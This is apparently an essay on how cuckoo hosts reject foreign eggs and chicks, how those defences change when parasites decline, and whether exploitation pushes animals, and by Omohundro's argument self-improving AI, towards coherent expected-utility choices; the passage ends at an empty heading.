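By the mid-2000s, researchers had rarely tested whether hosts reject foreign chicks. Grim surveyed 73 field studies of common cuckoo hosts published between 1985 and 2005. Researchers had experimentally tested 54 host species with foreign eggs but only five with foreign chicks. Of the 16 studies that dealt with cuckoo chicks, only two had set out to test whether hosts discriminated against them.

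Eggs are much easier to study than chicks. A researcher can paint a model egg and usually see the result within days, but a model chick can't beg. Many studies also stopped before the chicks left the nest, so they would have missed the desertions that Grim recorded after two weeks. Hosts might also respond less obviously, by bringing a foreign chick less food or by neglecting it after it leaves the nest.

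In 2011, Grim wrote that every recent paper that had looked for discrimination against parasite chicks had found some evidence of it. This may partly reflect where researchers chose to look, and studies that find nothing may be less likely to be published. Slow growth is also weak evidence of discrimination, since a cuckoo can grow slowly just because its hosts bring the wrong food.

Attisano (2026) summarises research on a cuckoo and its host in New Caledonia, including a 2018 study of visual discrimination between chicks that come in more than one form. Varied chicks could make mimicry harder for a cuckoo, as varied eggs do for the cuckoo-finch.

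Nobody has yet tested Lotem's central assumption in a host known to reject chicks. Researchers could give first-time fairy-wren parents a lone cuckoo to raise, mark the birds, and see whether they later abandon their own young. Grim has called for long-term experiments of this kind that control what each bird encounters in its first nest. If the misled parents went on to raise their own chicks normally, misimprinting could not be what stops hosts like these from learning to recognise their young.

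## How do defences change when parasites become rare or disappear?

Cuckoos have become scarce in much of England, and people have introduced some host species to islands without cuckoos. If rejecting eggs does harm in nests without a parasite, hosts in these places should benefit from stopping. Some largely stopped within about a decade, while others still reject strange eggs after two centuries.

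### Fixed and conditional rules

A host with a fixed rule treats a given egg the same way whatever the risk of parasitism. A host with a conditional rule also responds to signs of danger, such as a cuckoo near the nest, so the same bird may keep an egg one year and remove a similar one the next. Biologists call this phenotypic plasticity. If all birds have fixed rules, a population's defences can change only when birds with one rule leave more young than birds with another, or when newcomers arrive, whereas birds with a conditional rule can change their behaviour within days.

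By Davies's figures for reed warblers, rejecting a well-matched egg is better than accepting it only if cuckoos parasitise more than about 19% of nests. Suppose warblers make half of their breeding attempts where the parasitism rate is 2% and half where it is 30%. With the same figures, a bird that always accepts would keep 3.36 eggs per nest on average, and one that always rejects would keep 3.30. A bird that follows a conditional rule, accepting where the risk is low and rejecting where it is high, would keep 3.48.

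A conditional rule is useful only if the risk of parasitism varies and the bird has some reliable sign of it. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline*, note that British reed warblers live in small patches of wetland, where the few local cuckoos can easily die out. The risk can differ between sites a few kilometres apart, and from year to year at the same site. Young warblers settle 47 kilometres from their birthplace on average, so they often face a different risk from their parents.

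### A cuckoo on the nest

The stuffed-cuckoo experiment is the clearest evidence that reed warblers follow a conditional rule. In Davies's figures, given earlier, rejection of well-matched model eggs rose from 3% to 56% when the warblers had seen a stuffed cuckoo on the nest. For 1985 and 1986, Thorogood and Davies report that 9 of 23 pairs (39%) rejected the egg after seeing a cuckoo, compared with 1 of 25 pairs that had not seen one. The two papers may have counted different trials, but both show a large increase.

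It is less clear why some of the warblers still accepted the egg. Davies suggested that a visit doesn't prove parasitism, because cuckoos sometimes inspect a nest without laying. But by his figures, a warbler that has seen a cuckoo on its nest should reject if more than about one visit in five leaves an egg. Unless most visits are inspections, the accepting pairs were probably making a mistake. Perhaps they didn't recognise the cuckoo, or could find nothing wrong with the egg.

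The common redstart, which nests in cavities, may also respond to the sight of a cuckoo. Samaš, Rutila and Grim found in *The common redstart as a suitable model to study cuckoo-host coevolution* (2016) that redstarts in Finland deserted 18.6% of the nests in which cuckoos had laid. They deserted only 5.6% of unparasitised nests and 1.4% of nests to which the researchers had added an egg. The egg alone apparently doesn't cause desertion, so the researchers think the main trigger is seeing the cuckoo lay.

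### Rejection after an earlier foreign egg

A laying cuckoo spends only a few seconds at the nest, and the host often doesn't see her, so the egg may be the only sign of danger. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, tested whether one foreign egg makes a host stricter about the next. They worked with grey bushchats in Yunnan, China, where cuckoos lay in 13% to 26% of bushchat nests. The cuckoos and the bushchats both lay blue eggs.

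The researchers added a white finch egg to each of 15 nests, and the bushchats rejected 14 of these eggs. They added a blue model egg to each of another 18 nests, and the bushchats rejected only one. At 11 more nests, they added the blue model after the bushchats had rejected a white egg, and the bushchats rejected the blue model at six of them.

The last group included only birds that had already rejected an egg, but any tendency for these birds to be stricter from the start can't explain a rise from 6% to 55%, because nearly all bushchats reject the white egg. Timing is a more serious problem, because the birds that received two eggs saw the blue one later in incubation, after more time to learn what their own eggs looked like. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to add a blue egg equally late to nests that had never held a white one.

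The result fits the experiments on great reed warblers and American robins, in which an obviously foreign egg also made hosts stricter. A bushchat that accepts a blue egg may therefore still be able to tell it from its own. Its response to one egg in a safe-looking nest poorly predicts how it would respond after an attack.

### Wicken Fen without many cuckoos

Cuckoos laid in 22% of reed warbler nests at Wicken Fen in 1985, but in 2–6% in 1995–1997. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of model eggs unlike their own fell from 75% to 25%. Thorogood and Davies continued the record to 2012, when cuckoos laid in 1% of nests. The number of warblers had stayed about the same.

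| Model egg added to the nest | Rejected in 1985–86 | Rejected in 1997 | Rejected in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the warblers' eggs | 31 of 42 (74%) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 11 of 59 (19%) |
| Like the warblers' eggs | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| Like the warblers' eggs, after a cuckoo appeared on the nest | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The warblers also became less aggressive towards cuckoos. In the 1980s, 96% of pairs mobbed a stuffed or model cuckoo at the nest, compared with fewer than half by 2012. They mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often in the 2000s as in the 1980s, so they hadn't become less aggressive overall.

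The fall in egg rejection was too fast for genetic change. Suppose each warbler had a fixed rule, every cuckoo disappeared in 1986, and rejecters then lost an average of 0.4 eggs from each clutch of four. In the haploid model, rejecters would take about 20 generations, or 40 years, to fall from 74% of the population to 25%, but the real fall took 11 years. The assumed loss is also probably much too high for birds that remove only odd-looking eggs, and a smaller loss would make the genetic change slower.

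Immigration is unlikely to explain the fall unless the newcomers started coming from different places. It could change a population faster than selection could, but young warblers from elsewhere were presumably already settling at Wicken Fen in 1985.

Thorogood and Davies found further evidence by comparing nests with different levels of risk. Warblers were more likely to reject an odd egg, and to mob a cuckoo, if cuckoos were laying in many nests when the warblers laid. The relationship for egg rejection was similar in other European populations of reed warblers, which suggests that the species follows much the same conditional rule across its range.

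This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the variation in risk came from comparing the 1980s with later years. Within 1985 and 1986 alone, the link between risk and rejection was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Warblers also rejected fewer eggs late in the season, even in 2012, when parasitism was too rare to show any seasonal change, so something other than cuckoos must also affect rejection. Late nesters may be younger, for example, or have less time to build another nest if they desert.

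### Learning from neighbours

Reed warblers can learn about cuckoos without meeting one at their own nest. In *Social transmission of a host defense against cuckoo parasitism*, Davies and Welbergen let warblers watch their neighbours mob a model of either a cuckoo or a harmless parrot. After watching neighbours mob a cuckoo, warblers mobbed cuckoos more at their own nests but didn't become more aggressive towards parrots. Watching neighbours mob a parrot didn't change their response to either bird.

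The warblers therefore learned about a particular enemy instead of just becoming more alarmed. Learning this alone would be risky because cuckoos look like hawks, and a warbler that approaches a hawk-like bird to identify it may be killed. According to Thorogood and Davies, about 30% more pairs mob cuckoos after watching their neighbours do so, a large enough effect to contribute to the changes at Wicken Fen.

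Learning from neighbours may also explain why the sight of a cuckoo no longer increased egg rejection in 1997 or 2012. The warblers' payoffs don't explain it well. Even when cuckoos are scarce, one that visits a nest is presumably about as likely to lay as before, so a warbler that sees it should still reject, unless warblers often mistake hawks for cuckoos.

Thorogood and Davies suggest that, as cuckoos declined, more of the warblers had never learned that cuckoos were a threat. *Combining personal with social information facilitates host defences and explains why cuckoos should be secretive*, a later study at Wicken Fen, supports this explanation. It reports that warblers defend themselves better when they have both seen a cuckoo themselves and received information from their neighbours. About 5% of nests received a cuckoo's egg during these experiments. At similarly low rates, a model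 cuckoo at the nest had no effect by itself.

This is a weakness of a rule that depends on experience. It reduces the harm from unnecessary rejection while cuckoos are rare, but it can leave warblers unprepared for the few cuckoos that remain. Warblers can regain their defences if cuckoos return, since a few experienced birds could alert many others. Until then, a warbler with a cuckoo on its nest may do worse than its parents would have, even if it inherited the same rule.

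### Hosts that do not adjust

Other hosts seem less flexible. In *An experimental test of host's life history traits modulation in response to cuckoo parasitism risk*, researchers exposed magpies in southern Spain to signs of a higher risk from cuckoos. These magpies rejected 35% of model eggs, compared with 41% in the untreated group. With only 54 nests across three groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, it doesn't support the idea that the earlier rise in rejection among Spanish magpies came from individual birds responding to more cuckoos.

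Thorogood and Davies point out that cowbird hosts may benefit less from adjusting their defences to the parasite's presence. A female cuckoo usually concentrates on one host species in a given habitat, so her presence is useful evidence of danger to that host. A cowbird near a warbler's nest is weaker evidence, because it may be looking for a sparrow's nest.

### Weavers on islands without cuckoos

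The village weaver, an African songbird, offers a longer test. In its native range, the diederik cuckoo lays eggs that resemble the weaver's. Each female weaver's eggs look much alike but differ in colour and spotting from other females' eggs. This makes a cuckoo's egg easier to recognise, because even a good copy of one female's eggs won't match most other clutches.

People brought village weavers from West Africa to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola more than two centuries ago, and from southern Africa to Mauritius in 1886. Neither island had a parasite whose eggs mimicked the weavers' eggs. The weavers have since gone through over 100 generations on Hispaniola and about 60 on Mauritius.

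In tests on Hispaniola between 1974 and 1982, weavers rejected only 15% of eggs that differed from their own in whether they had spots. Cruz and Wiley (1989) concluded in *The decline of an adaptation in the absence of a presumed selection pressure* that egg rejection had declined without cuckoos. Sixteen years later, Robert and Sorci found that weavers there rejected 67.5% of eggs that differed in colour and spotting. They inferred that rejection had quickly returned after the shiny cowbird reached the island in the 1970s.

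Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism*, showed that the host had neither lost nor regained its defence, although the two studies together seemed to show it doing both in about sixteen years. In the same population, he found 15% rejection using methods close to Cruz and Wiley's and 64% using methods close to Robert and Sorci's. The rates differed because Robert and Sorci had used eggs that were less like the host's.

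Lahti then compared the island birds with weavers in The Gambia and South Africa. On the islands, eggs within a clutch had become more varied and the differences between females had shrunk, so another female's egg was harder to pick out. Weavers on Hispaniola rejected 15% of local eggs that differed from their own in spotting, compared with 55% in The Gambia, but this gap may partly reflect the change in the eggs rather than only a decline in the birds' ability to recognise foreign ones.

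To separate these changes from any change in the birds' response, Lahti took South African eggs to Mauritius and painted eggs on Hispaniola in African colours. The island weavers were as likely as the African ones to reject a foreign egg, once he allowed for how much it differed from the host's own. Nor had they become clumsier at rejecting eggs, since only 3 of the 48 weavers that rejected a foreign egg on Hispaniola also lost one of their own, compared with 13 of 32 in The Gambia.

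The weavers had therefore kept their response to strange eggs, but their own eggs had lost some of the traits that make strange ones easy to recognise. If diederik cuckoos reached Hispaniola, the weavers there would probably reject fewer cuckoo eggs than African weavers do, even though they are just as good at judging differences between eggs. If we counted only rejections, it would look as if the response itself had weakened.

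In *Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes in a cuckoo host*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014) found that the egg colours of the red-billed leiothrix, an Asian songbird, changed after people introduced it to Hawaii, but its rejection of foreign eggs did not.

Tests with model eggs can also miss a defence that survives. *Model eggs fail to detect egg recognition in host populations after brood parasitism is relaxed* compares plain prinias in mainland China with those on Taiwan, where parasitism has relaxed. The Taiwanese birds accepted 95% of white model eggs, compared with 36% on the mainland. But when the researchers used real foreign eggs of one kind, both populations rejected about 71%. The Wicken Fen experiments used only model eggs, so the warblers there may reject real foreign eggs more often than the 2012 figure suggests.

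### What does an unused defence cost?

Whether selection removes a defence depends mainly on how much harm the defence does in nests without a parasite. The table shows how quickly fixed rejection would disappear in the haploid model if parasites vanished when 99% of birds were rejecters.

| Share of its eggs a rejecter loses by mistake | Generations until 1% reject | Share still rejecting after 100 generations |
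|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 90 | 0.3% |
| 5% | about 180 | 37% |
| 1% | about 910 | 97% |
| 0.1% | about 9,200 | 99% |

Davies and his colleagues estimated the 10% loss for reed warblers that reject well-matched eggs. Weavers seem to lose much less. In 45 nests where Lahti only handled and marked the eggs, the birds rejected their own eggs in only two, possibly because of the marks. With losses that small, we would expect most weavers on Hispaniola to still be rejecters. Even if their defence is slightly harmful, it could take many more centuries to disappear.

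Lahti suggested that rejection survives because a bird uses it only when it finds a strange egg. While the parasite is away, the defence can do little harm, and selection can hardly act on it. Lahti (2009) notes that genetic differences can accumulate when they don't affect what an animal does. Egg colour, by contrast, appears on every egg the bird lays, so selection can act on it even without the parasite. Recognition may also use parts of the brain that the bird needs for other tasks, and selection for those tasks would then help to preserve it.

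California ground squirrels show the same contrast between behaviour and a bodily defence. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* reports that some populations still throw earth and other material at snakes, and can tell snake species apart, hundreds of thousands of years after selection from snakes relaxed. Their resistance to venom changed much faster.

The same reasoning applies to conditional rules. Thorogood and Davies suggest that keeping the senses and learning that adjust its defences may be little burden to a warbler, even if the defences themselves are a heavy one. Warblers from places with cuckoos also breed in places without them, which would help to keep the rule in both.

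### Rejecters with few or no parasites

Some mainland birds also still reject foreign eggs where brood parasites are absent. *Persistence of host defence behaviour in the absence of avian brood parasitism* (Peer, Kuehn and colleagues, 2011) reports that every Bohemian waxwing tested in North America rejected foreign eggs, although these waxwings live apart from both cowbirds and common cuckoos. *Defence behaviour against brood parasitism is deeply rooted in mainland and island scrub-jays* (2006) concludes that continuing to eject eggs puts scrub-jays at little disadvantage.

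Peer (2004), in *Fate of Grackle (Quiscalus spp.) Defenses in the Absence of Brood Parasitism*, concluded that most grackle species have also kept rejecting foreign eggs in the absence of parasites. The exception is the common grackle, whose varied eggs make it likely to reject its own by mistake. We would expect this if the harm a defence does in unparasitised nests determines whether it lasts.

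Very long isolation may eventually remove rejection elsewhere too. Yang separately compared parrotbills, which are small Asian songbirds, on Taiwan and in mainland China. The two populations had been apart for 2 to 3 million years, and rejection was much weaker on Taiwan. The Taiwanese birds had kept their ancestors' single egg colour, while the mainland birds had evolved several. Rejection might also have become stronger on the mainland after the split, so loss on the island may not explain the whole difference.

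Three bunting species in Guizhou, China, strongly reject foreign eggs even though cuckoos seem to use their nests rarely. *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reports one parasitised nest for each species.

| Species | Nests with a parasite's egg | Blue model eggs rejected | Red model eggs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow-throated bunting | 1 of 115 (0.9%) | 25 of 28 (89%) | 10 of 13 (77%) |
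| South rock bunting | 1 of 222 (0.5%) | 32 of 36 (89%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Crested bunting | 1 of 25 (4%) | 16 of 16 (100%) | Not tested |

Zhang and colleagues think that cuckoos may once have parasitised these buntings heavily, and that the birds have kept a defence from that time. But nobody knows how often cuckoos parasitised them. Ground-nesting buntings may also remove odd objects because these could attract predators. The true parasitism rate is also uncertain, because the buntings remove about nine in ten foreign eggs and could get rid of many cuckoo eggs before a researcher sees them.

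Rejection could even benefit the buntings now. If cuckoos use 0.5% of nests and a bunting saves 2.5 of its own eggs each time it removes a cuckoo egg, rejection is worthwhile as long as the bunting loses fewer than about one of its own eggs by mistake per 80 unparasitised nests. Mistakes could easily be that rare when the foreign egg is as different as the blue models. The benefit would be tiny, though, and is more likely to help preserve an existing defence than to have produced it.

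Some birds may also reject eggs to defend against females of their own species that lay in their nests. Ruiz-Raya, Soler and colleagues (2016), in *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula*, describe evidence that thrushes evolved egg rejection for this reason. But in the island weavers, such parasitism should have preserved the distinctive eggs as well as egg rejection, so Lahti thought the threat was probably weak there.

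### Can parasites return to old hosts?

If hosts lose their defences when parasites leave, parasites could rotate between host species, abandoning a host once it rejected most of their eggs and returning after it had begun to accept them again. Rothstein (2001), in *Relic behaviours, coevolution and the retention versus loss of host defences*, noted that most earlier work had stressed the loss of defences.

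If hosts keep rejecting foreign eggs after a parasite disappears, the parasite will find it much harder to return to them. A cuckoo that laid poorly matched eggs in a former host's nests could lose nearly all its young, even if that host had not met a cuckoo for thousands of years. Peer argued that if most birds keep their defences, parasites will have to specialise on a few hosts and will rarely be able to reuse old ones. A return would be easier where hosts have become naive, as at Wicken Fen, or where their eggs have become easier to copy, as on Hispaniola.

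## Does exploitation make an animal's choices coherent?

Many hosts of cuckoos and cowbirds have evolved ways to get rid of foreign eggs, and a few get rid of foreign chicks. A host can get better at raising its own young in this way without its choices becoming any more consistent with one another, so these defences don't show that exploitation pushes an animal towards choices that all serve the same ends.

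### The money pump

An animal's choices are coherent if they fit together as the pursuit of one consistent set of preferences. Coherence is usually defined more exactly as maximising expected utility. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it values that outcome, then picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent that doesn't choose this way can lose things it values and get nothing in return.

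The simplest argument concerns circular preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose this person has an apple and will pay a cent to swap any fruit for one they like better. A trader can sell them a quince for the apple and a cent, then a pear for the quince and a cent, and then the original apple for the pear and a cent. They end up with the same apple and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle. This is called a money pump.

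No set of numbers can describe these preferences, because the apple would have to be worth more than the pear, the pear more than the quince, and the quince more than the apple.

Omohundro (2007) pointed out in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that beliefs about chance can lead to similar losses. Suppose a gambler thinks that each horse in a two-horse race has a 60% chance of winning. The gambler would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first horse wins, and the same for a ticket on the second. A bookmaker who sells both at that price collects $1.20 and pays out a dollar, whichever horse wins.

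In each case, the victim loses by their own standards, because they want the money they are giving away.

### What does a cuckoo's host lose?

A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo loses fitness, meaning that it leaves fewer descendants. That isn't the same as losing by its own preferences.

If the warbler prefers to put food into begging mouths, a cuckoo lets it do this at about the normal rate, and for longer than its own chicks would. The warbler raises none of its own young, but it gets plenty of what it prefers. If it instead prefers to feed its own chicks and mistakes the cuckoo for one of them, its preferences still don't conflict. Nobody knows whether either description is right, so the warbler clearly shows only that a consistent rule can serve fitness badly.

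Throwing out a strange egg but feeding a strange chick doesn't violate the economists' test of consistency, though it looks more like a contradiction. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, explain how little that test rules out. You fail it if you choose A when you could have had B, and another time choose B when you could have had A. Two choices can therefore conflict only if they share at least two options. A warbler can keep or remove a strange egg, and it can feed or desert a strange chick. Those choices share no options, so they can't conflict.

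An experimenter could look for a real conflict by putting two foreign eggs in a nest and recording which one the host removes first. If hosts removed blue eggs before brown ones, brown before white, and white before blue, their choices would form a cycle. We wouldn't expect this from a host that ranks eggs by how much they differ from its own. A cycle could happen if the host compared colours first and looked at size only when the colours were close.

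Berg and Gigerenzer argue that consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour that helps an animal survive and breed. They were commenting on work by Alex Kacelnik and colleagues, which included an example in which female ruffs, a kind of wading bird, do worse when they follow one of the usual consistency rules. A warbler that fed every cuckoo and threw out all its own chicks could be perfectly consistent and still leave no descendants.

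### Cycles that selection can favour

Animals sometimes choose in cycles. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* describes a monkey, Ada, whose choices between foods formed several cycles when she was full. For most pairs, she chose the same food both times, but two choices per pair are too few to show that the cycles reflected stable preferences. As the study's title suggests, choices may also become more consistent when food matters more.

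Biologists have offered several explanations for apparently irrational choices. Two of the simplest, mentioned in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, are that the mistakes may do too little harm for selection to remove them and that the animal's decision-making machinery may not be capable of anything better. An experiment can also create the inconsistency. According to *Are Animals As Irrational As Humans?* (2004), Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Kacelnik suggested that training with different sets of options can leave animals in different physical states. For example, an animal trained with poor food may be hungrier, and so have good reason to choose differently.

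A cycle of preferences can also be the best policy. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, modelled an animal that gathers food as fast as it can while foods appear and disappear. For some values in the model, its best choices were B over A, C over B and A over C. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this result requires that the foods available now help predict what will be available soon, and that at least one food takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

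A simpler example, with fixed times instead of their probabilities, shows how this can happen. An animal finds two foods at once and wants to eat as much as possible before both are gone.

| Food | Value | Minutes to eat | Minutes before it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 3 |

Given A and B, the animal should eat A first, because B will still be there four minutes later. If it started with B, it would lose A. Given B and C, it should eat B first, because C will still be there two minutes later, whereas B would be gone after it ate C. Given A and C, it can eat only one, so it should take C, which is worth more. It therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and gets the most food possible each time.

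Herbert Gintis, an economist quoted in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), objected that such results are not anomalous. The animal only seems to break the rules because it has more than three options. In the example, it is choosing "A and then B" over "B alone", rather than simply A over B. Described this way, its choices are coherent. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a short commentary on the paper, makes much the same point.

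This seems right, but it makes incoherence harder to detect. An observer who doesn't know what the animal expects to happen next can't tell a sensible plan from a real cycle. Berg and Gigerenzer complain that almost any behaviour can pass the test if we describe the options finely enough. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange on Monday and an orange to an apple on Tuesday is consistent if a Monday apple and a Tuesday apple count as different things.

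The animal in the example could still fall into a money pump. Suppose an experimenter lets it have only one food and offers to swap it for another in return for a crumb. If the animal keeps following the rule that worked in the wild, it will swap B for A, A for C and C for B, giving up a crumb each time. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) describes the general problem that several rules may do well in the environment where they evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new one.

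Starlings are a real example. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave them a choice between two uncertain rewards. The birds preferred the less likely reward if choosing it told them straight away whether food was coming, although they couldn't use the information and lost food as a result. In the wild, the same preference could help a predator, which can give up a chase as soon as it knows the prey will escape.

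Something similar may have happened to hosts when parasites arrived. Before that, a bird that kept every egg and a bird that removed only very odd ones would have raised almost the same number of young. Selection would have barely favoured one rule over the other until cuckoos began to lay in the hosts' nests.

Some hosts also change how they respond to the same egg, as grey bushchats did after finding an obviously foreign one. The change is probably sensible, because the foreign egg was good evidence that a parasite was around. A strict test of consistency might still count it against them, since the foreign egg was no longer there when they made the second choice.

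### A bird and a car bumper

Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that evolution puts strong pressure on animals to be rational, but "only in the situations that actually occur". He gave the example of a male bird that took his reflection in a car bumper for a rival. The bird flew at it for hours and came back every day for a month.

If such bumpers had been common while the species was evolving, Omohundro said, males that ignored them would have left more young than males that attacked them. Because there were no bumpers, selection never acted on the bird's response to them. Selection acts only on past conditions, so evolution can leave all kinds of irrational behaviour in situations that seldom arise.

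Omohundro contrasted this with a self-improving artificial system, which could examine situations it had never encountered and remove weaknesses before they caused a loss. A reed warbler cannot revise its own rules in this way.

The bumper example shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of failure. Omohundro described it as exposing a weakness in the bird's preferences and mentioned it alongside circular preferences, but his evidence that something had gone wrong was that the bird wasn't producing more offspring. The bird's rule, "attack any male in my territory", is consistent but, like the warbler's, did badly in an unusual situation.

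### The argument from exploiters

Bumpers gain nothing when a bird attacks them, whereas a cuckoo leaves more young when a host's rule fails. This suggests a way to extend Omohundro's claim. If exploiters seek out or create the situations in which a rule fails, those situations may not stay rare for long. Put as strongly as possible, the argument is:

1. A faulty rule loses something in some situation.
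2. Exploiters profit from that situation, so they make it common.
3. The loss causes selection against the rule.
4. A better rule is available at an acceptable cost.
5. The better rule makes the animal's choices more coherent overall, and isn't just a local repair.

If all five were true of most faulty rules, exploitation would gradually make animals coherent. Both this extension and the use of cuckoo hosts to test it are inferences from Omohundro's claim. The host studies measured how birds respond to eggs and chicks, and how many young they raise. They weren't designed to measure coherence.

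### Does the rule lose anything?

Many hosts clearly lose young by accepting a parasite, and the loss is no smaller if the parents are following their rule exactly.

But a loss in one situation doesn't show that the rule is faulty. Where cuckoos are scarce, as in most of Britain, reed warblers do better by accepting well-matched eggs, even though they sometimes raise a cuckoo.

Circular preferences also do no harm until something offers the right swaps in the right order. A person with the fruit preferences described earlier could live happily in a town that sold only apples and pears.

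### How common can exploiters make it?

Exploiters can make a rare situation common. In some places, cuckoos lay in over half of great reed warbler nests. A cowbird that destroys a warbler's nest may also create a new chance to exploit the same rule. Unlike the bumper, a parasite can spread wherever the rule works in its favour.

This is limited because parasites become scarcer as rejection spreads among their hosts, and because an exploiter can run out of victims. Suppose a host population would grow by 50% each generation without cuckoos, and parasitised nests produce no host young. The population would shrink once cuckoos used more than a third of nests, unless hosts arrived from elsewhere. A cuckoo that takes too much from its hosts therefore leaves fewer nests for its own descendants, whereas a money pump can keep running until its victim has no money.

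Parasitism never becomes common in many hosts, so the rare-enemy effect still applies even though cuckoos depend entirely on exploiting these birds.

Exploiters also make only some failures common, because they have no reason to cause failures that don't benefit them. An animal could have many rules that would do badly in unusual situations, but meet exploiters of only one or two. Exploitation would then leave the other rules unchanged, as Omohundro expected evolution to do.

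### Does the loss change the rule?

Species that cuckoos can't use as hosts seldom reject strange eggs, which is the strongest evidence that losses to parasites change how hosts behave. Selection seems to have shaped hosts' responses to a situation that many individual hosts never met.

Selection can act weakly on how an animal behaves in a common situation if a different rule would make little difference to its survival or reproduction there. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* gives an example. Suppose an animal must survive for a long time before it can breed, and predators are either common or rare for that whole time. If the animal can't tell which, it may do best to behave as though predators are rare, because where they are common it will almost certainly die whatever it does.

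For example, half the animals might live where predators are common. There, 2% of cautious animals and 1% of bold ones survive to breed. The other half live where predators are rare, and 50% of cautious animals and 60% of bold ones survive, because bold animals find more food. Overall, 26% of cautious animals and 30.5% of bold ones survive, so selection favours boldness, even though caution doubles the chance of survival for half the animals.

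Cape bulbuls are a similar case among hosts. They can't remove the cuckoo's egg and would lose even more by deserting the nest, so selection works against desertion.

A change in behaviour also doesn't show that selection has changed the rule behind it. The reed warblers at Wicken Fen rejected fewer eggs as cuckoos declined, but they probably followed the same conditional rule throughout.

### Is a better rule available?

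Some hosts have developed better rules, as village weavers have for dealing with foreign eggs and gerygones have for dealing with cuckoo chicks. These cases count against the idea that hosts accept parasites because nothing better is possible.

Other hosts have worse options. Reed warblers often reject one of their own eggs by mistake when the cuckoo's egg is a good match, and hosts of evicting cuckoos could learn to recognise the cuckoo chick as their own. For phoebes, a better rule may be possible in principle, but a mutation for it may never have arisen.

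The exploiter can also make a better rule harder to find, as cuckoos do when their eggs evolve to match the host's. A car bumper, by contrast, doesn't become more like a rival bird as birds learn to ignore it. Exploitation therefore increases the benefit of a better rule, but may also increase the drawbacks of having one.

Choosing coherently can take a lot of time. Berg and Gigerenzer describe a shopper who looks at only the first and last items in a long catalogue and buys the better one. The shopper may choose A over B in one edition and B over A in another, just because the pages are in a different order. These choices are inconsistent, but reading every page might take more time than a better purchase is worth.

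In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher Spurrett (2018) makes the related argument that selection will often favour internal states that represent the value of different actions, because an animal has to weigh food, water, safety and mating against one another. If efficiency were all that mattered, animals should represent these values completely and consistently. None do, because such a system takes resources to build and run.

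### A coherent bird or a local repair?

The best evidence that hosts become more coherent comes from their decisions about eggs. A host that follows Reeve's acceptance threshold weighs the probability that an egg is foreign against the harm of each possible mistake. An agent maximising expected utility would do the same if it valued each outcome by the number of young saved.

Some hosts seem to come fairly close to this. Fairy-wrens and reed warblers can become more likely to reject when cuckoos are around, so they are using several pieces of evidence for one end. Spurrett uses the reed warbler to illustrate how cognition can help an animal respond to a varied environment. Inferring that this also makes the bird more coherent goes a step further, but it is reasonable for this part of its behaviour.

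Improving one defence doesn't necessarily make the rest of the bird's behaviour more coherent. A reed warbler can become much better at recognising eggs and still feed any chick in its nest. The reason may be strategy-blocking, in which one defence removes the benefit of another. If so, better egg recognition makes selection less likely to produce chick recognition.

Many defences also look too narrow to count as a general improvement. The thrushes that reject browner eggs more readily than bluer ones may do well against the parasites they usually meet, but they aren't responding consistently to how much an egg differs from their own. The Czech reed warblers' time limit on care doesn't require them to prefer their own young.

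A repair may even create another problem. If Zhong and colleagues are right, a defence against cuckoos interferes with egg retrieval in Daurian redstarts.

Spurrett describes a clear case of local repair in sea slugs, which eat almost anything. While laying, a slug releases a hormone that stops it from eating, so it doesn't eat its own eggs. The slug needn't value the eggs for this to work. Selection has prevented a disastrous choice without giving the slug consistent preferences about food and offspring.

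Animals can also evolve consistent choices without an exploiter. Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked a set of genetically different females in a consistent order, and left more offspring by choosing the females they preferred. Males often choose between females, so an inconsistent ranking could regularly reduce how many offspring a male leaves. Frequent, important choices of the same kind may do more to make behaviour coherent than an exploiter that attacks one weak point.

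The last premise is therefore the least secure. A host can stop losing its young without its choices becoming more coherent overall, and selection doesn't favour coherence for its own sake. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, a study of apparently irrational choices, states that "natural selection does not operate under principles of coherence".

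A weaker conclusion may still be right, which is that agents tend to fix the inconsistencies that affect what they care about most. They could do this without ever maximising one measure of value everywhere. A reader suggested this in a comment on *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, an essay arguing that neither humans nor other animals pursue a single fixed goal. Many hosts fit a similar pattern, although natural selection, rather than the bird itself, fixes the inconsistencies.

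### Coherence as a pressure

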